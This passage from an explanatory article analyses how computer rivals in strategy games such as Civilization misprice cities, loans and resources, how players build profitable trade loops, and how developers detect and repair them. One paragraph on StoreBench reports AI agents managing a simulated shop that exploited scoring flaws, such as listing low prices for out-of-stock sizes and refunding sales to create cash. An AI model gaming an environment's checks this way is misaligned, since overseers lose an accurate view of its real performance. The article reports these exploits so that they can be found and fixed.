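A computer rival was better placed than any player to make these calculations. Players had to guess R from a graph, as Fitz noted, but the game needs every term to determine whether a town flips, so the pricing rule could have used the same numbers.

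*Civilization IV* may crudely discount cities that could return to their seller. A player in *Question* says its computer rivals pay little for a city unless their own culture already dominates it, when they would be most likely to keep it. This pricing may be weaker in peace talks. Meatlord, in *Unwanted War?*, reports three wars in which a rival demanded a key city in exchange for peace but accepted a badly placed town with one citizen instead. Another player suggested giving away a town deep inside one's own culture so that it would flip back, but didn't know whether this would work.

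### Loans in *Civilization V*

A promise of payment can also return to its seller. If a deal ends early, the player who was paying keeps the rest of the money. In *Civilization V*, players could borrow a lump sum from a computer rival by promising it gold per turn.

Denniz (2011) opened *Banned Exploits*, a discussion of which trades a competition should forbid, where players compared the rates they could get. A friendly rival usually paid about 22.5 gold up front for 1 gold per turn over 30 turns. One player reported about 21 on Deity, the hardest difficulty level. At the usual rate, a borrower who keeps to the deal pays back 30 gold for every 22.5 received, so the rival makes a profit. But a declaration of war cancels the remaining payments, and the rival loses money if war comes before the 23rd payment.

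The difference between 22.5 and 30 gives the lender some protection. Suppose each turn carries the same chance p of cancellation, including the turn of the first payment, and let s = 1 − p. The lender can expect to receive

s + s² + … + s³⁰ = s(1 − s³⁰) / (1 − s).

This equals 22.5 when p is about 1.9 percent, or 2.1 percent if the first payment is certain, as in the formula for the town. At any higher risk, the lender loses gold on average. The calculation assumes that the lender values later payments as much as immediate ones. At g = 0.95, thirty guaranteed payments of 1 gold would be worth only 14.9 gold, so the lender would have overpaid even an honest borrower.

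At a risk of 1.9 percent per turn, about 44 percent of loans fail before the thirtieth payment. The lender can afford this because many of those failures come late, after it has recovered most of its money. If every borrower who defaulted did so before paying anything, the lender could afford only one default in every four loans, since three-quarters of 30 is 22.5.

The price was higher in *Civilization III*. Spoonwood, in *GPT for lump sums*, gives the rate as a lump sum of 18 gold for 1 gold per turn, provided the player has not damaged their reputation. Over a twenty-turn deal, that discount covers a cancellation risk of about 1 percent per turn. The reputation condition makes the higher price easier to defend, because a player who has kept earlier deals is presumably more likely to keep the next one.

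Computer rivals in *Civilization V* paid more for luxuries up front than in instalments, even though paying up front was riskier. A player in *What do you consider an exploit?* complained that a rival would rather pay 300 gold at once than 9 gold per turn plus 17 gold, a total of 287 over 30 turns. After a later patch, according to Nonevah in *Lump sum vs GPT trades*, a rival would pay either 240 gold at once or 7 gold per turn, a total of 210. A player called Jegg pointed out that an enemy could pillage the luxury and cancel the deal, so a buyer should offer less when it pays in advance. A buyer paying in instalments can stop when the luxury stops arriving. At the loan rate of 22.5 gold up front for each gold per turn, the offer of 9 gold per turn plus 17 gold is worth only about 220 gold up front.

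Players in *What do you consider an exploit?* disagreed about whether the computer rivals' pricing accounted for this risk. One gave the developers the benefit of the doubt and supposed they had included a risk assessment with bad numbers, while another was sure they had not included one. A third proposed comparing what a rival pays up front with what it pays over time, but noted that a discount could reflect time preference as easily as risk.

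A cleaner test would vary only the risk of default, for example by asking for a loan of the same length with and without an army on the rival's border. No one in the thread reports trying this. The player who gave the rate of 22.5 found that rivals paid much less if they disliked the borrower, but attitude is a weak proxy for the risk of default because a player on excellent terms with a rival can still be planning to attack it.

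### When the seller chooses the moment

So far p has stood for bad luck, but a player can also cancel a loan on purpose. The method in *The Ultimate Civilization 5 Exploit* is to find a rival with 3,000 to 5,000 gold, enter a golden age to raise income to about 200 gold per turn, sell all of that income to the rival for a lump sum, and then declare war. At 22.5 gold for each gold per turn, this would bring in 4,500 gold. The player who quoted that rate thought 2,000 to 3,000 was more realistic, because a rival agrees only if it has several times the sum in its treasury.

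A fixed p gives the wrong price for such a loan. Let the borrower owe a gold per turn for 30 turns, and let K be the borrower's loss, in gold, from breaking the deal. After k payments, breaking it saves a × (30 − k) gold. The saving is greatest at the start, so if K doesn't change, the borrower should break the deal immediately or not at all. The promise is worth 30a to a patient lender if K is more than 30a, and nothing if K is less.

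The size of the loan therefore matters. Hardly anyone would start a war to avoid paying 30 gold, but a borrower who owes 200 gold per turn can avoid paying 6,000 by starting one. The players' figures show no discount for larger loans, since 1 gold per turn brought 22.5 gold and 2 brought 45. Players who plan to default also have an incentive to ask for the largest loan they can get.

K can be large. A player in *What do you consider an exploit?* lists the drawbacks of declaring war for money: no research agreements or other trade with the victim, permanent damage to relations, the disapproval of the victim's friends, and the need for an army that can survive the war. The player wrote that doing it at the wrong time could lose you the game. But a player who was going to attack anyway would face those drawbacks with or without the loan, so for that player K is close to zero.

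A seller can break some deals without going to war. Denniz's list of tactics includes pillaging the resource one has just sold, or letting barbarians pillage it. A player in *The Ultimate Civilization 5 Exploit* adds that barbarians prefer to capture settlers and workers, so the seller should keep those away from the resource. To the buyer, this would look like an ordinary raid. A developer who estimated p from the games of players who defend their resources would set it too low for this seller.

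Sellers can influence the return of a town as well. DeepO, in *Culture Flip Formula*, recommends cutting the road to a rival's surrounded city so that it loses its luxuries and falls into disorder, which doubles H. Or the seller can simply attack. For the town in the earlier example, the value to the buyer depends on what the seller does next:

| What happens after the sale | Chance of return each turn | Value at g = 0.95 |
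|---|---|---|
| The town never goes back | 0 | 20y |
| The seller waits for a flip | 8.2% | 7.8y |
| The seller keeps the town in disorder | 16.6% | 4.8y |
| The seller retakes it after one turn | 100% | y |

A town is worth nothing to its buyer if the seller attacks it before it has yielded anything. A player in *Trading Towns* had read of a game in which someone founded about ten tiny towns, placed an attacking unit beside each, gave them all to a rival, and captured them in one turn. The towns were so small that capturing them destroyed them. The rival still counted them as a huge loss and made large concessions for peace, so its high valuation of towns hurt it even though it had paid nothing for these.

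The seller can also regain the asset from a third party that took it from the buyer. Redbled sold captured cities to an ally when the enemy was about to recapture them. The enemy took the city from the ally, then Redbled took it from the enemy and could sell it again. The ally may have had no chance of losing the city directly to Redbled, but the city was still nearly worthless to it, so p has to include losses to third parties.

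A buyer therefore has to work out which action after the sale would benefit the seller most (the seller's best response) and what the asset would be worth after that action. Assuming the worst would be too pessimistic, because almost any seller could ruin almost any deal by starting a war, and a buyer that always expected one would never buy anything. If the seller would lose more than it gained by retaking the town, the buyer can disregard an attack and use the figure for a flip, with or without disorder.

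The seller's gain from retaking the town depends partly on what the next buyer will pay. Suppose the town yields 1 gold per turn and a war to recover it costs the seller 15 gold. The war is worth fighting if other rivals would pay 20 gold for the town, but not if they would pay at most 8. With the lower resale price, the current buyer is much more likely to keep the town.

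## Finding exchanges that can be repeated for profit

A player who can resell a town at full price each time it comes back has an exploit loop, but needs a revolt or a war to regain the town. Other loops exploit the rival's own prices. A developer can search for these systematically with a method programmers also use on currency markets.

### Searching a table of trades

The developer lists every exchange that the rival would accept at a given moment, then treats the list as a graph. Each good is a node, and each exchange is an arrow, or edge, from the good the player gives to the good the player gets. The edge's rate is the amount received for each unit given. If the rates along a path back to the starting good multiply to more than one, the player ends with more of that good than they started with. *Why negative edge weights?* (Hadzilacos, 2023) explains the method with currencies but notes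 that the nodes can be any goods that people exchange.

Suppose a rival accepts three trades involving gold, iron and diplomatic favour, a currency that players of *Civilization VI* spend on votes and can also trade:

| Player gives | Player gets | Rate | −ln(rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 gold | 1 favour | 0.125 | 2.079 |
| 2 favour | 3 iron | 1.5 | −0.405 |
| 1 iron | 6 gold | 6 | −1.792 |
| Whole cycle | | 1.125 | −0.118 |

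The player can buy 10 favour for 80 gold, swap it for 15 iron and sell the iron for 90 gold. None of the three trades looks like a mistake on its own.

A game with dozens of goods has too many cycles to check one by one, but logarithms make a faster search possible. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so rates that multiply to more than one have logarithms that add up to more than zero. Reversing the signs, as in the last column, turns a profitable loop into a cycle whose edge weights add up to less than zero. Shortest-path algorithms can detect such a negative cycle.

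The usual choice is the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which gives the starting good a distance of 0 and every other good an infinite distance. It then goes through all the edges repeatedly, lowering a good's distance whenever an edge provides a shorter route to it. In the example, favour gets a distance of 2.079, iron gets 1.674, and gold drops from 0 to −0.118. Each further trip round the cycle would lower all three distances by another 0.118. Without a negative cycle, the distances in a graph of n goods stop falling after at most n − 1 passes, because a path that visits no good twice has at most n − 1 edges. If a distance still falls on the next pass, the graph contains a negative cycle, which the program can recover by tracing the edges backwards.

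Sedgewick and Wayne's *Arbitrage.java* is a short program that finds exchanges that can be repeated for profit. Given a table of five currencies, it finds a loop that turns 1,000 US dollars into 741 euros, then 1,012.21 Canadian dollars, then 1,007.14 US dollars. At worst, its running time grows with the cube of the number of currencies, which is fast enough for a game's trade list. Sedgewick and Wayne warn that rounding errors in the logarithms can make the program fail on some inputs. Games also trade in whole units, so the developer should confirm any loop by making the trades in the game.

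When there are several rivals, the developer can give each edge the best rate that any of them offers. A profitable cycle may then exist only because the rivals need different things. Buying iron where it is plentiful and selling it where it is scarce, for example, is ordinary trade. A profitable cycle with a single rival is much better evidence of a mistake.

Such a cycle is impossible if the rival gives each good one fixed value and never accepts less value than it gives. If gold, favour and iron are worth a, b and c to the rival, it will give at most a/b favour for each gold, b/c iron for each favour and c/a gold for each iron, and these three rates multiply to exactly 1. In the example, the rival sells three iron for favour that costs 16 gold, or about 5.3 gold per iron, then buys the iron back for 6 gold each. A loop with one rival therefore requires the rival's value for some good to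 change between steps. Fixed values can still be wrong. A rival that always priced towns at twice their worth would overpay for every one, but nobody could profit by trading in a circle with it.

### The money pump

Decision theorists, who study what makes choices rational, call someone with this problem a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells the story of a professor choosing between three contracts:

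- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

The professor prefers A to B and B to C, since each step up in prestige costs only a little salary, but prefers C to A because C pays much more. The professor starts with A and pays the dean $20 for each of three swaps: A for C, C for B, and B for A. The professor now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same swaps.

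Gustafsson traces the term "money pump" to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips, and the example to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey. They may have been making a weaker point, that someone with these preferences would regret any choice.

Philosophers use the money pump to argue that circular preferences are irrational. A common objection is that a professor who knew about all three offers in advance could avoid the loss by reasoning backwards. Once holding B, the professor would pay to return to A, so swapping C for B would mean ending up with A and less money. The professor prefers C to that, and so would stop at C. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard money pump, but argues that other versions work even against people who reason backwards.

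The standard version is enough for most scripted opponents. Gustafsson uses the term "myopic choice" for judging each decision as if it were the only one you would ever make. *Civilization IV*'s `AI_considerOffer` does much the same when it compares the two sides of a deal without accounting for what the player will offer next.

The town sale is a slightly different mistake, since the rival's preferences may be consistent. Better forecasting would fix it, but would not help a rival whose prices for the same goods contradict each other.

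### Limited losses and unlimited gains

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines exploitation without requiring the trader to return to the starting position. The paper is about programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, and it treats those probabilities as prices. If a program gives a statement a 50 percent chance of being true, anyone can buy or sell a share in it for 50 cents. The share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.

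A trader exploits these prices if there is a limit to how much it could lose but no limit to how much it could gain. More precisely, the set of plausible values of its net holdings, taken over all days, is bounded below but not above. A value is plausible if the holdings would have that value under some assignment of true and false to the statements that is consistent with everything proved so far.

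Suppose the program prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the proof arrives, the shares could turn out to be worthless, so each purchase puts another 50 cents at risk. After the proof, every share is worth a dollar, so the trader makes 50 cents a day. If the proof takes ten days, the trader never has more than about $5 at risk, while the profit grows without limit.

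No single deal meets this definition, however outrageous. Most loops in games don't strictly meet it either, because rivals run out of gold and games end. A developer can instead ask whether the player's gains would keep growing if the rival's treasury kept refilling. The limit on losses also matters, because a gambler who borrowed more for every bet could have unlimited possible gains too.

The definition also covers prices that move over time. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if the price of a statement kept rising above one level and falling below a lower one forever, a trader could buy low and sell high each time. Prices that no trader can exploit must therefore settle. Prices in a game don't have to, because a good's usefulness can change, as iron's does in a war, while the truth of a statement never does. A developer who sees a rival's price swing has to check whether the good's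 usefulness changed with it.

The paper requires only that no *efficiently computable* trader, meaning one that can work out its trades in a reasonable time, can exploit the prices. Game testing has a similar limit, since a failed search rules out only the loops it could have found.

### What the table leaves out

*On the Just-In-Time Discovery of Profit-Generating Transactions in DeFi Protocols* (Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2021) compares cycle search with a more general method for finding profitable trades on cryptocurrency platforms, where programs set prices by formula.

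On these platforms, a larger purchase gets a worse price. Zhou and colleagues' first tool used Bellman-Ford to find a loop, increased the amount traded only until revenue stopped rising, then rebuilt the graph with the new prices. Because it traded each loop as soon as it found one, it could miss a larger profit. In one case, it made 0.11 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) from a loop, which eliminated another that would have made 0.20.

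Some profitable sequences are not cycles. In February 2020, an attacker made a trade on the platform bZx that returned no asset but moved a price on another exchange. Before that trade, a round trip between ether and a bitcoin token on that exchange returned only 75 percent of the money. Afterwards it made a profit, which a search of the original prices could not have revealed. Zhou and colleagues' second tool modelled how each action changes balances and prices, then used a theorem prover, software that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to find a profitable sequence. It found the attack and showed that the opportunity had existed for 69 days.

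The second tool, a theorem prover, required much more work. Its 96 possible actions can form roughly 10¹⁵⁰ sequences without repeats, and Zhou and colleagues used rules of thumb to cut these to 600. They also had to model each platform by hand. On 150 days of past data, the simple cycle search would have earned 4,103 ether and the theorem prover 1,552. It therefore makes sense to start with cycle search and use a fuller model for the cases it can't detect.

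One of the rules of thumb, which discards any sequence that makes a trade and immediately reverses it on the same market, would be a bad idea in a game. Such a sequence normally loses money, but with computer rivals it is one of the first things to try.

Games have their own versions of the first bZx trade. A player can change a rival's prices by declaring war, making friends or giving away a city, none of which appears in a table of exchange rates. Hadzilacos warns that currency rates can change halfway through a sequence of trades and leave the trader with a loss. A game player waiting thirty turns for payment faces the same risk. Earlier deals can also use up a rival's gold or change its attitude, so the second round may earn less than the first.

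To account for all this, each node would have to represent a state of the game, including who owns what, who is at war and which deals are active. A strategy game has too many states to list, so the model can include only the few variables that affect the prices under test.

### Loops in *Civilization VI*

Players have reported loops with several different causes. The simplest is a rival that sells something for less than it will pay for it. CanadianVIking described such a case after a 2020 update, involving relics and other great works in the ancient era, the first period of the game. A rival refused the player's offer of 1 favour for a great work, but when asked what it would take, it asked for 1 favour. The player bought the work, sold it back at market value, bought it again for 1 favour, and could repeat this until every known rival had run out of gold, resources and favour. In the player's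 experience, this stopped working in the next era.

The rival in this loop resembles the professor with the three contracts. It prefers 1 favour to the relic and the relic to a pile of gold, but presumably prefers the gold to 1 favour. Favour alone sometimes allowed a similar loop. Hans Tork, in *[GS] Trade Mechanics seem to be broken in GS deity(Possible Exploit)*, reported in 2019 that it cost 5 gold to buy and sold for 7 to 10. At those prices, two trades would turn 100 gold into 140 to 200.

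Hans Tork complained mainly that prices reset after each deal. The player needed nitre, a resource for gunpowder units, and found that an ally would sell 1 nitre for 6 gold but wanted more than twice as much for 2. After the sale, the next nitre again cost 6 gold, so the player bought all 12 of the ally's nitre one at a time, for 72 gold in total.

Selling worked the same way. A rival would pay about 206 gold, or 8 gold per turn, for 1 coal. It offered a lower rate for 2 coal in one deal, but would pay 206 gold for each if they were sold separately. Hans Tork calculated that 150 coal would bring 30,900 gold, or 1,200 gold per turn. This seems to be a projection, since buyers would need that much gold and enough room to store the coal.

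The pricing rule lowers the value of extra coal, but apparently counts only the coal in the current deal. A search for cycles could miss this repeatable sale because the coal never returns to the player, so the cycle is incomplete. Comparing the price of ten units in one deal with the total for ten single deals would test for it directly.

Even a real discrepancy may yield little profit. Mik1984, in *[NFP] 1.0.6.9[Exploit]Single item trade deal AI milking*, claimed that a rival who would pay 9 gold for 30 iron could be made to pay 60 by buying the iron one at a time. Another player replied that a rival with full stores may offer 1 gold for any amount, and that the gain was fairly small for so much clicking. A tester should therefore record whether the loop exists, how much each round earns and how many rounds are possible.

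Some loops repeatedly trigger an event that the game rewards. In *What should we consider as exploits?*, a discussion of rules for a *Civilization VI* competition, a player described conquering all but one small city of a rival and ensuring that the last one would rebel. The rebellion temporarily eliminated the rival. The player then captured the city from the rebels and liberated it, which brought the rival back and earned 300 diplomatic points. The city would rebel again, so the player could repeat the process. At Hans Tork's prices of 7 to 10 gold per point of favour, each liberation would be worth 2,100 to 3,000 gold if the rivals could afford to buy the favour. The player later noted that a patch seemed to have closed the loop.

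A perfect valuation function would not prevent this loop, because nobody overpays for anything during a liberation. The game rewards each liberation as a good deed, whether or not the same player caused the collapse. The thread also describes a city so close to another nation's capital that it keeps changing sides. Each time, the player pillages the land around it, captures it, repairs the damage and lets it go again. In both cases, as with the sold towns and broken loans, the player gets something back without buying it.

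### A market without an opponent

In *Age of Empires II*, a real-time strategy game, players buy and sell resources at a market that sets prices by a formula. One playable civilization, the Saracens, pays unusually low market fees. hjourleif reported in *Saracen market can be exploited to generate infinite gold* that a Saracen player could sell 100 wood for 27 gold and buy it back for 26. A macro that pressed the two keys automatically earned up to 280 gold a minute, about as much as 13 villagers mining gold.

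The formula explains why. The market keeps an underlying price P for 100 units of a resource, and the Age of Empires Wiki says that P falls by 3 after each sale of 100 units and rises by 3 after each purchase. The Saracen fee is 5 percent, so the player sells at 0.95P and buys back at 1.05(P − 3). The profit is

0.95P − 1.05(P − 3) = 3.15 − 0.1P,

which is positive whenever P is below 31.5. Wood starts at 100, and after 24 sales P is 28. The player then sells for 26.6, which rounds to 27, and buys back for 26.25, which rounds to 26. This also fits hjourleif's instruction to begin with at least 2,500 wood, enough for 25 sales.

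Other civilizations normally pay a 30 percent fee, so their profit would be 3.9 − 0.6P. This is positive only if P is below 6.5, and the market never lets P fall below 20. With no fee, the profit would be the full price step at any price. A player in *Exploit using Saracen market* says this happens in *Star Wars: Galactic Battlegrounds*, where one faction can sell for 100 and buy back for 98.

To find the loop, a search has to update the market's prices after every trade, as Zhou and colleagues' search did. At fixed prices, buying at 1.05P and selling at 0.95P loses almost 10 percent. The loop is profitable only because the player's own sale lowers the price before the purchase.

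The profit also depends on the size of the price step. If P moved by 2 instead of 3, the profit would be 2.1 − 0.1P, which is positive only when P is below 21. The loop would then fail because the game never charges less than 23 gold for a purchase. A player in *Exploit using Saracen market* seems to say that an earlier update had increased the step, although someone replying to hjourleif called the loop "an ancient bug". A developer who changes one of these constants should run the search again.

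The market makes no judgements that could be corrected, but human opponents can interfere. In another reply to hjourleif, someone pointed out that an opponent can trade to move the price, and the macro will then lose money on every round. No one interferes in this way to protect a computer rival that sells relics for 1 favour.

### Players and automated testers

Players are good at finding loops, partly because there are so many players and partly because they notice prices that look wrong. Hans Tork found one when he only wanted some nitre. Players' reports can also be excellent. For example, hjourleif supplied the version number, seven steps to reproduce the problem and a recording of a match. But these players found the problems after the games had been released.

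Studios are trying to find exploits earlier by training agents to play against their own AI. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) tested the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of Electronic Arts' ice hockey game *NHL 26*. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacking player, rewarding it mainly for goals. To keep its tricks within human ability, they gave it controls available to human players, let it act only once every five frames and smoothed its stick movements.

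In 20 separate runs of ordinary training, the agent learned to exploit only two weaknesses, with a snapshot from the left in nine runs and a backhand from the right in eleven. A developer would have to fix those weaknesses before training was likely to reveal others.

RAID, a method from Fuchs and colleagues, avoids the wait. Once an agent has learned to score, RAID records its most common type of shot and its average shooting position over 100 goals. The next agent gets no reward for that type of shot within two metres of that position, so it has to find a different way to score. Thirty rounds took 48 hours on one computer. The first ten all produced strategies that scored at least 10 percent of the time, but only three of the last eleven did.

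When Fuchs and colleagues showed their first results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. This is good evidence that RAID finds the kind of exploits testers look for. People still had to decide which strategies were exploits and which were legitimate ways to score. They also had to check any fixes by hand, because a second run may by chance miss an exploit that still works.

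A trading version could reward an agent for increasing its wealth, but not through deals that resemble those it had already found. Otherwise, an agent that discovered the coal trick might keep selling coal and never try a relic. The developer would have to decide which deals count as similar, perhaps those that sell the same good to the same rival. That is harder than measuring two metres on the ice. Even in the hockey version, some agents scored without shooting, and the original setup did not record this as a strategy.

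Language models can test games without extra training. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, a paper from Riot Games, Maniar and Banatt (2026) gave several models tools for moving, talking, fighting and trading in an unpublished role-playing game. They prepared 48 sets of quests, each with a clean version and a version containing a planted bug. The tested models could not see the game's code. A separate model, which could see the code and the list of planted bugs, judged their reports. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each found 31 of the 48 planted bugs. Astra also found 11 bugs that nobody had planted, and the judge confirmed 98.5 percent of its reports.

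The planted bugs included unreachable objects, misleading directions and quests that interfered with each other, but none of the categories covered repeatable trades. The results therefore don't show how well these agents would find a trade loop. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) has a similar limitation. It reports that language-model agents found four previously unknown bugs in two commercial online games, but these were logic and performance bugs. An agent told to finish a quest has little reason to sell the same relic twice, but Maniar and Banatt found that instructions about playing style changed what their agents did. Asking an agent to get as rich as possible by trading would therefore be an easy experiment.

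The system can also turn a successful playthrough into a script that repeats the actions without a language model. One such script finished the whole game in 7.6 minutes. A studio that discovers a trade loop could script it the same way and run the script on every new version of its game.

Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026), in *StoreBench*, used this kind of test for economic exploits. They built a simulated clothing shop for AI agents to manage, then audited 756 trial runs and examined the code. Simulated customers, for example, judged a product's price by the median across all its sizes, including those out of stock. An agent could therefore list a low price for a size it didn't have and charge more for the sizes in stock. Another flaw let the agent create spendable cash by refunding a sale before the money for it had arrived.

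Raghuvanshi and colleagues wrote a test for each exploit, and the tests run whenever the code changes. They also wrote a scripted "exploiter" that tries every exploit. After the repairs, the exploiter averaged 0.04 on the shop's scoring scale, while scripted managers that traded honestly averaged between 0.46 and 0.76.

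## Repairing the valuation or the trading rules

A developer who finds a trade loop can correct the price that makes it profitable or change the rules so that players can't complete it. Correcting the price does less harm to honest players, but changing the rules is usually easier. The developer can fix a scripted opponent by editing its code, but may have to retrain a learned one.

### Forbidding the sale

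Firaxis appears to have dealt with the town sale in *Civilization III* by removing city sales. *Vox Populi* kept them, with restrictions. In *Is it possible to disable VP diplomacy trading restrictions?*, Saiph300 noted that rivals would only sell cities they had conquered. A developer explained that the project's players had voted to stop owners from selling cities they had founded.

Saiph300 thought the proper solution was a better formula, based on territory, resources, population and distance from the buyer's capital. The developer replied that two of the project's programmers had tried to get rivals to value cities properly and had struggled. A person can often see at once that a sale is unwise when a program would need complex logic to do so. For example, the buyer may be unable to send troops to defend a new border city, or the seller may be able to take the gold, declare war and recover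 the city. Distance from the capital is a rough guide to the first risk, but nothing on Saiph300's list helps assess the second.

A counterproposal was also based on the view that valuing a city involves too many considerations. Outside peace deals, the only city trade it would have allowed was the return of a captured city to its original owner for a tenth of its real value. At that price, selling a city and then retaking it would rarely be worth the trouble.

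The code the developer posted has several other safeguards. Outside peace deals, a rival won't buy a city younger than about 42 turns. The comment on this rule reads "prevent cheesy exploit: founding cities just to sell them". A rival also won't sell a city that it has traded before, or buy one that it is trying to liberate. According to a comment beside the last rule, the code should ideally check whether the city is at risk of recapture.

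None of these rules estimates the chance that a sold city will return to its seller. The closest one applies only in peace deals and lowers a city's value if the side receiving it is about to capture it anyway. If that side has at least two units next to the city and the city is down to 30 percent of its health, the formula counts 60 percent of the city's value. A similar check on the *seller's* units in peacetime would catch a player who parks an army beside a city before selling it.

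One safeguard may even do the opposite of what was intended. Its comment says a rival shouldn't buy a city if the rival has no land nearby, unless the seller has no other land nearby either. But the code below the comment refuses the city only if *neither* side has other land nearby. It therefore turns down an isolated city that the rival might hold, and allows the sale of a city surrounded by the seller's territory, which is the classic town sale.

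The ban on selling self-founded cities has also blocked honest trades. A player replying to y10 in *Question about Tradeable Cities with AI* described founding a city to swap for a neighbour's badly placed one, which left both sides with more compact territory. Under the new rule, the player had to conquer the neighbour's city and then hand over the replacement with an editing tool.

The next reply called the old system very exploitable, but added that players could now sell *conquered* cities to a third party for everything that party had. The ban removes the cheapest source of cities to sell, but doesn't change how much a rival will pay for one.

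The ban also doesn't apply to peace deals, and neither does the minimum age. By the posted code, a player who is losing a war could found a worthless town, surrender it in the peace deal and retake it later. Peace deals need their own tests, as Firaxis learned from the *Civilization VI* bug described in *AI Peace Deal Bug/Exploit*, which it fixed in the next version. The *Vox Populi* code prevents that bug, because a rival gives up nothing in a peace deal unless it is surrendering.

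### Keeping lump sums apart from instalments

*Civilization IV* closed the loan exploit with a single rule that stopped players from trading a lump sum for per-turn payments, according to its designer, Soren Johnson, on the blog Designer Notes.

The rule works because payment and delivery stop together. Nonevah reported that a luxury in *Civilization V* could be priced at either 240 gold at once or 7 gold per turn for 30 turns. If war breaks out after four turns, a buyer on instalments has paid 28 gold, while a buyer who paid in advance has spent 240 gold for the same four turns of the luxury.

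The rule doesn't stop the city sale. The game treats a city as a permanent item because it changes hands once, and a lump sum is also permanent, so the rule allows the swap even though the seller will have the city back in twelve turns.

*Vox Populi* has the same rule by default, though players can turn it off in a settings file. Saiph300 understood the reason for the rule but complained of being stuck on 998 gold when something cost 1,000, with no rival willing to provide the other 2. In *Brave New World*, an expansion for *Civilization V*, Firaxis instead restricted lump sums to players who had signed a declaration of friendship, except in peace deals. This presumably discourages default, since the borrower has to betray a friend, but it also prevents honest cash sales to everyone else. *Vox Populi* dropped that restriction.

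Developers can also change what a player keeps after breaking a deal. In *Civilization V*, two players could sign a research treaty that eventually gave each a free technology. According to Valve's *Product Update*, a later patch withheld the technology from a player who ended the treaty by declaring war. The change does not penalize a partner who honors the treaty.

Another option is to prevent the seller from recovering the asset. Players of *Vox Populi* can buy each other's votes in a world congress, but a war releases the votes, so buyers may pay only with per-turn items. One proposal would have locked the votes whatever happened afterwards and allowed lump sums. Buyers could then safely pay in advance, because the votes could not return to the seller. Cities are harder to lock, because a ban on attacking any city that was once sold would be odd in a war game.

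### Limits that remember earlier deals

In *Civilization IV*, according to *My personal thread*, the largest lump sum a rival will hand over to a particular player is

population × (turns since they met + 10) × leader's percentage − gold already paid to that player.

Suppose the rival has a population of 50, met the player 90 turns ago and has a leader whose percentage is 5. The limit is 50 × 100 × 0.05 = 250 gold. Once the rival has paid that much, the limit drops to zero, then rises by 2.5 gold a turn if the population stays the same. A player with a perfect loop still has to wait 100 turns for the next 250 gold, even if the developer doesn't know the loop exists.

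The limit applies equally to a player selling something valuable. It covers only gold, so a rival could still trade away technologies for too little. Each rival also has a separate limit.

A second limit makes the rival keep enough gold to cover twelve turns of losses at its current rate. Players found they could get around this by throwing the rival into anarchy, a period without a government. Its expenses then fall to about zero, and it will part with its reserve.

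The limit on gold per turn applies to each deal separately. Most rivals will promise at most a tenth of their population in gold per turn, which is 8 for a population of 80. If such a rival has 16 gold per turn to spare, the player can get all of it by making the deal twice.

Some rules depend on a specific past event rather than a total. The Hall of Fame, a fan competition for *Civilization V*, told players who broke a deal for a resource not to resell it until the original deal would have expired. A game could enforce this automatically. A player who kept letting barbarians wreck a silk plantation could then sell the silk no more often than an honest trader.

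Firaxis used a similar idea in *Civilization VI*. Civilization's *Patch Notes* (2019) for 2 April list a "one-time cap" on the favour a player can earn for reviving each eliminated rival, which looks like the fix for the liberation loop. Players who revive a rival only once still earn the full reward.

### The 2019 repair that players could repeat

The same update tried to fix the trade in strategic resources. Hans Tork had complained that rivals kept no record of how much they had already bought or sold. According to the update notes, rivals used to pay full value until their stores were full, and would now stop doing so once they had a decent stockpile.

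The patch initially made the pricing worse. A player in the *Antarctic Late Summer Patch Discussion Thread* reported that every rival would pay decent gold for 10 iron but only 1 gold for 20. Firaxis released a hotfix and wrote in its notes that the value of a large quantity now "properly levels off".

Under the new system, the amount a rival would pay levelled off as the quantity rose, but separately in each deal. One player spent ten minutes testing the system and found a rival willing to pay 9 gold per turn plus 16 gold for 11 oil, but nothing extra for a twelfth unit in the same deal. The rival made the same offer for another 11 oil every time the player came back. Selling 33 oil in three deals would therefore bring 27 gold per turn plus 48 gold, compared with 9 gold per turn plus 16 gold in a single deal.

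Takfloyd, the player who had complained about this cap, still thought the worst exploits were gone and said it was now possible to play "without feeling like a cheater". Dennis Shirk of Firaxis replied that the rest of the correct behaviour was now in place, and that rivals would lose interest once they had bought twice what they needed. A limit like that depends on the buyer's total stock, so players can't get round it by splitting a sale into smaller deals.

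However, after the next big update, a player in *June 2019 Patch notes discussion* (2019) found inconsistent prices when trying to buy coal from Australia, which had 211 units. Five units cost 468 gold in one deal, but 95 gold when bought one at a time in the same session, at 19 gold each.

Later, players found that the stock limit caused problems too, because it kept them from selling iron to rivals who needed it. In *AI limit for strategic ressource purchases does not scale with gamespeed*, a player reported that rivals stopped paying properly for a resource at 40 units, whatever the game's speed. That is enough for two knights at normal speed, but only one at the slower Epic speed, where knights cost more. On Marathon, the slowest setting, a swordsman costs 60 iron, so a rival can't buy enough for even one, as a player pointed out in *AI shouldn't only buy 40 strategic resources on Marathon*.

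*Vox Populi* has a version of the splitting problem. *Strategic Resource Valuation* describes a player who could get 2 gold per turn for each of four horses sold separately, but only 5 for all four together. Rounding may explain most of this. Suppose a horse is worth 60 points to a rival with no surplus, and 40 points equal 1 gold per turn. Under the published multipliers, the four horses are worth 60, 51, 42 and 33 points. The total of 186 points rounds up to 5 gold per turn. Sold separately, the horses round up to 2, 2, 2 and 1, for a total of 7. If rounding is the cause, the valuation is sound and the developer needs to fix the rounding.

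### A gap between buying and selling prices

In Johnson's later strategy game, *Old World*, buying a resource costs twice what selling it brings in, according to PC Gamer's *Soren Johnson says Civ 3's bargaining table was a 'big mistake'* (2022). The gap is smaller in the open-source game *0 A.D.*, where players get 10 percent less for what they sell and pay 10 percent more for what they buy, according to Wildfire Games' *Other features*. A hundred food therefore buys about 82 wood, and if prices don't move, trading the wood back yields only 67 food.

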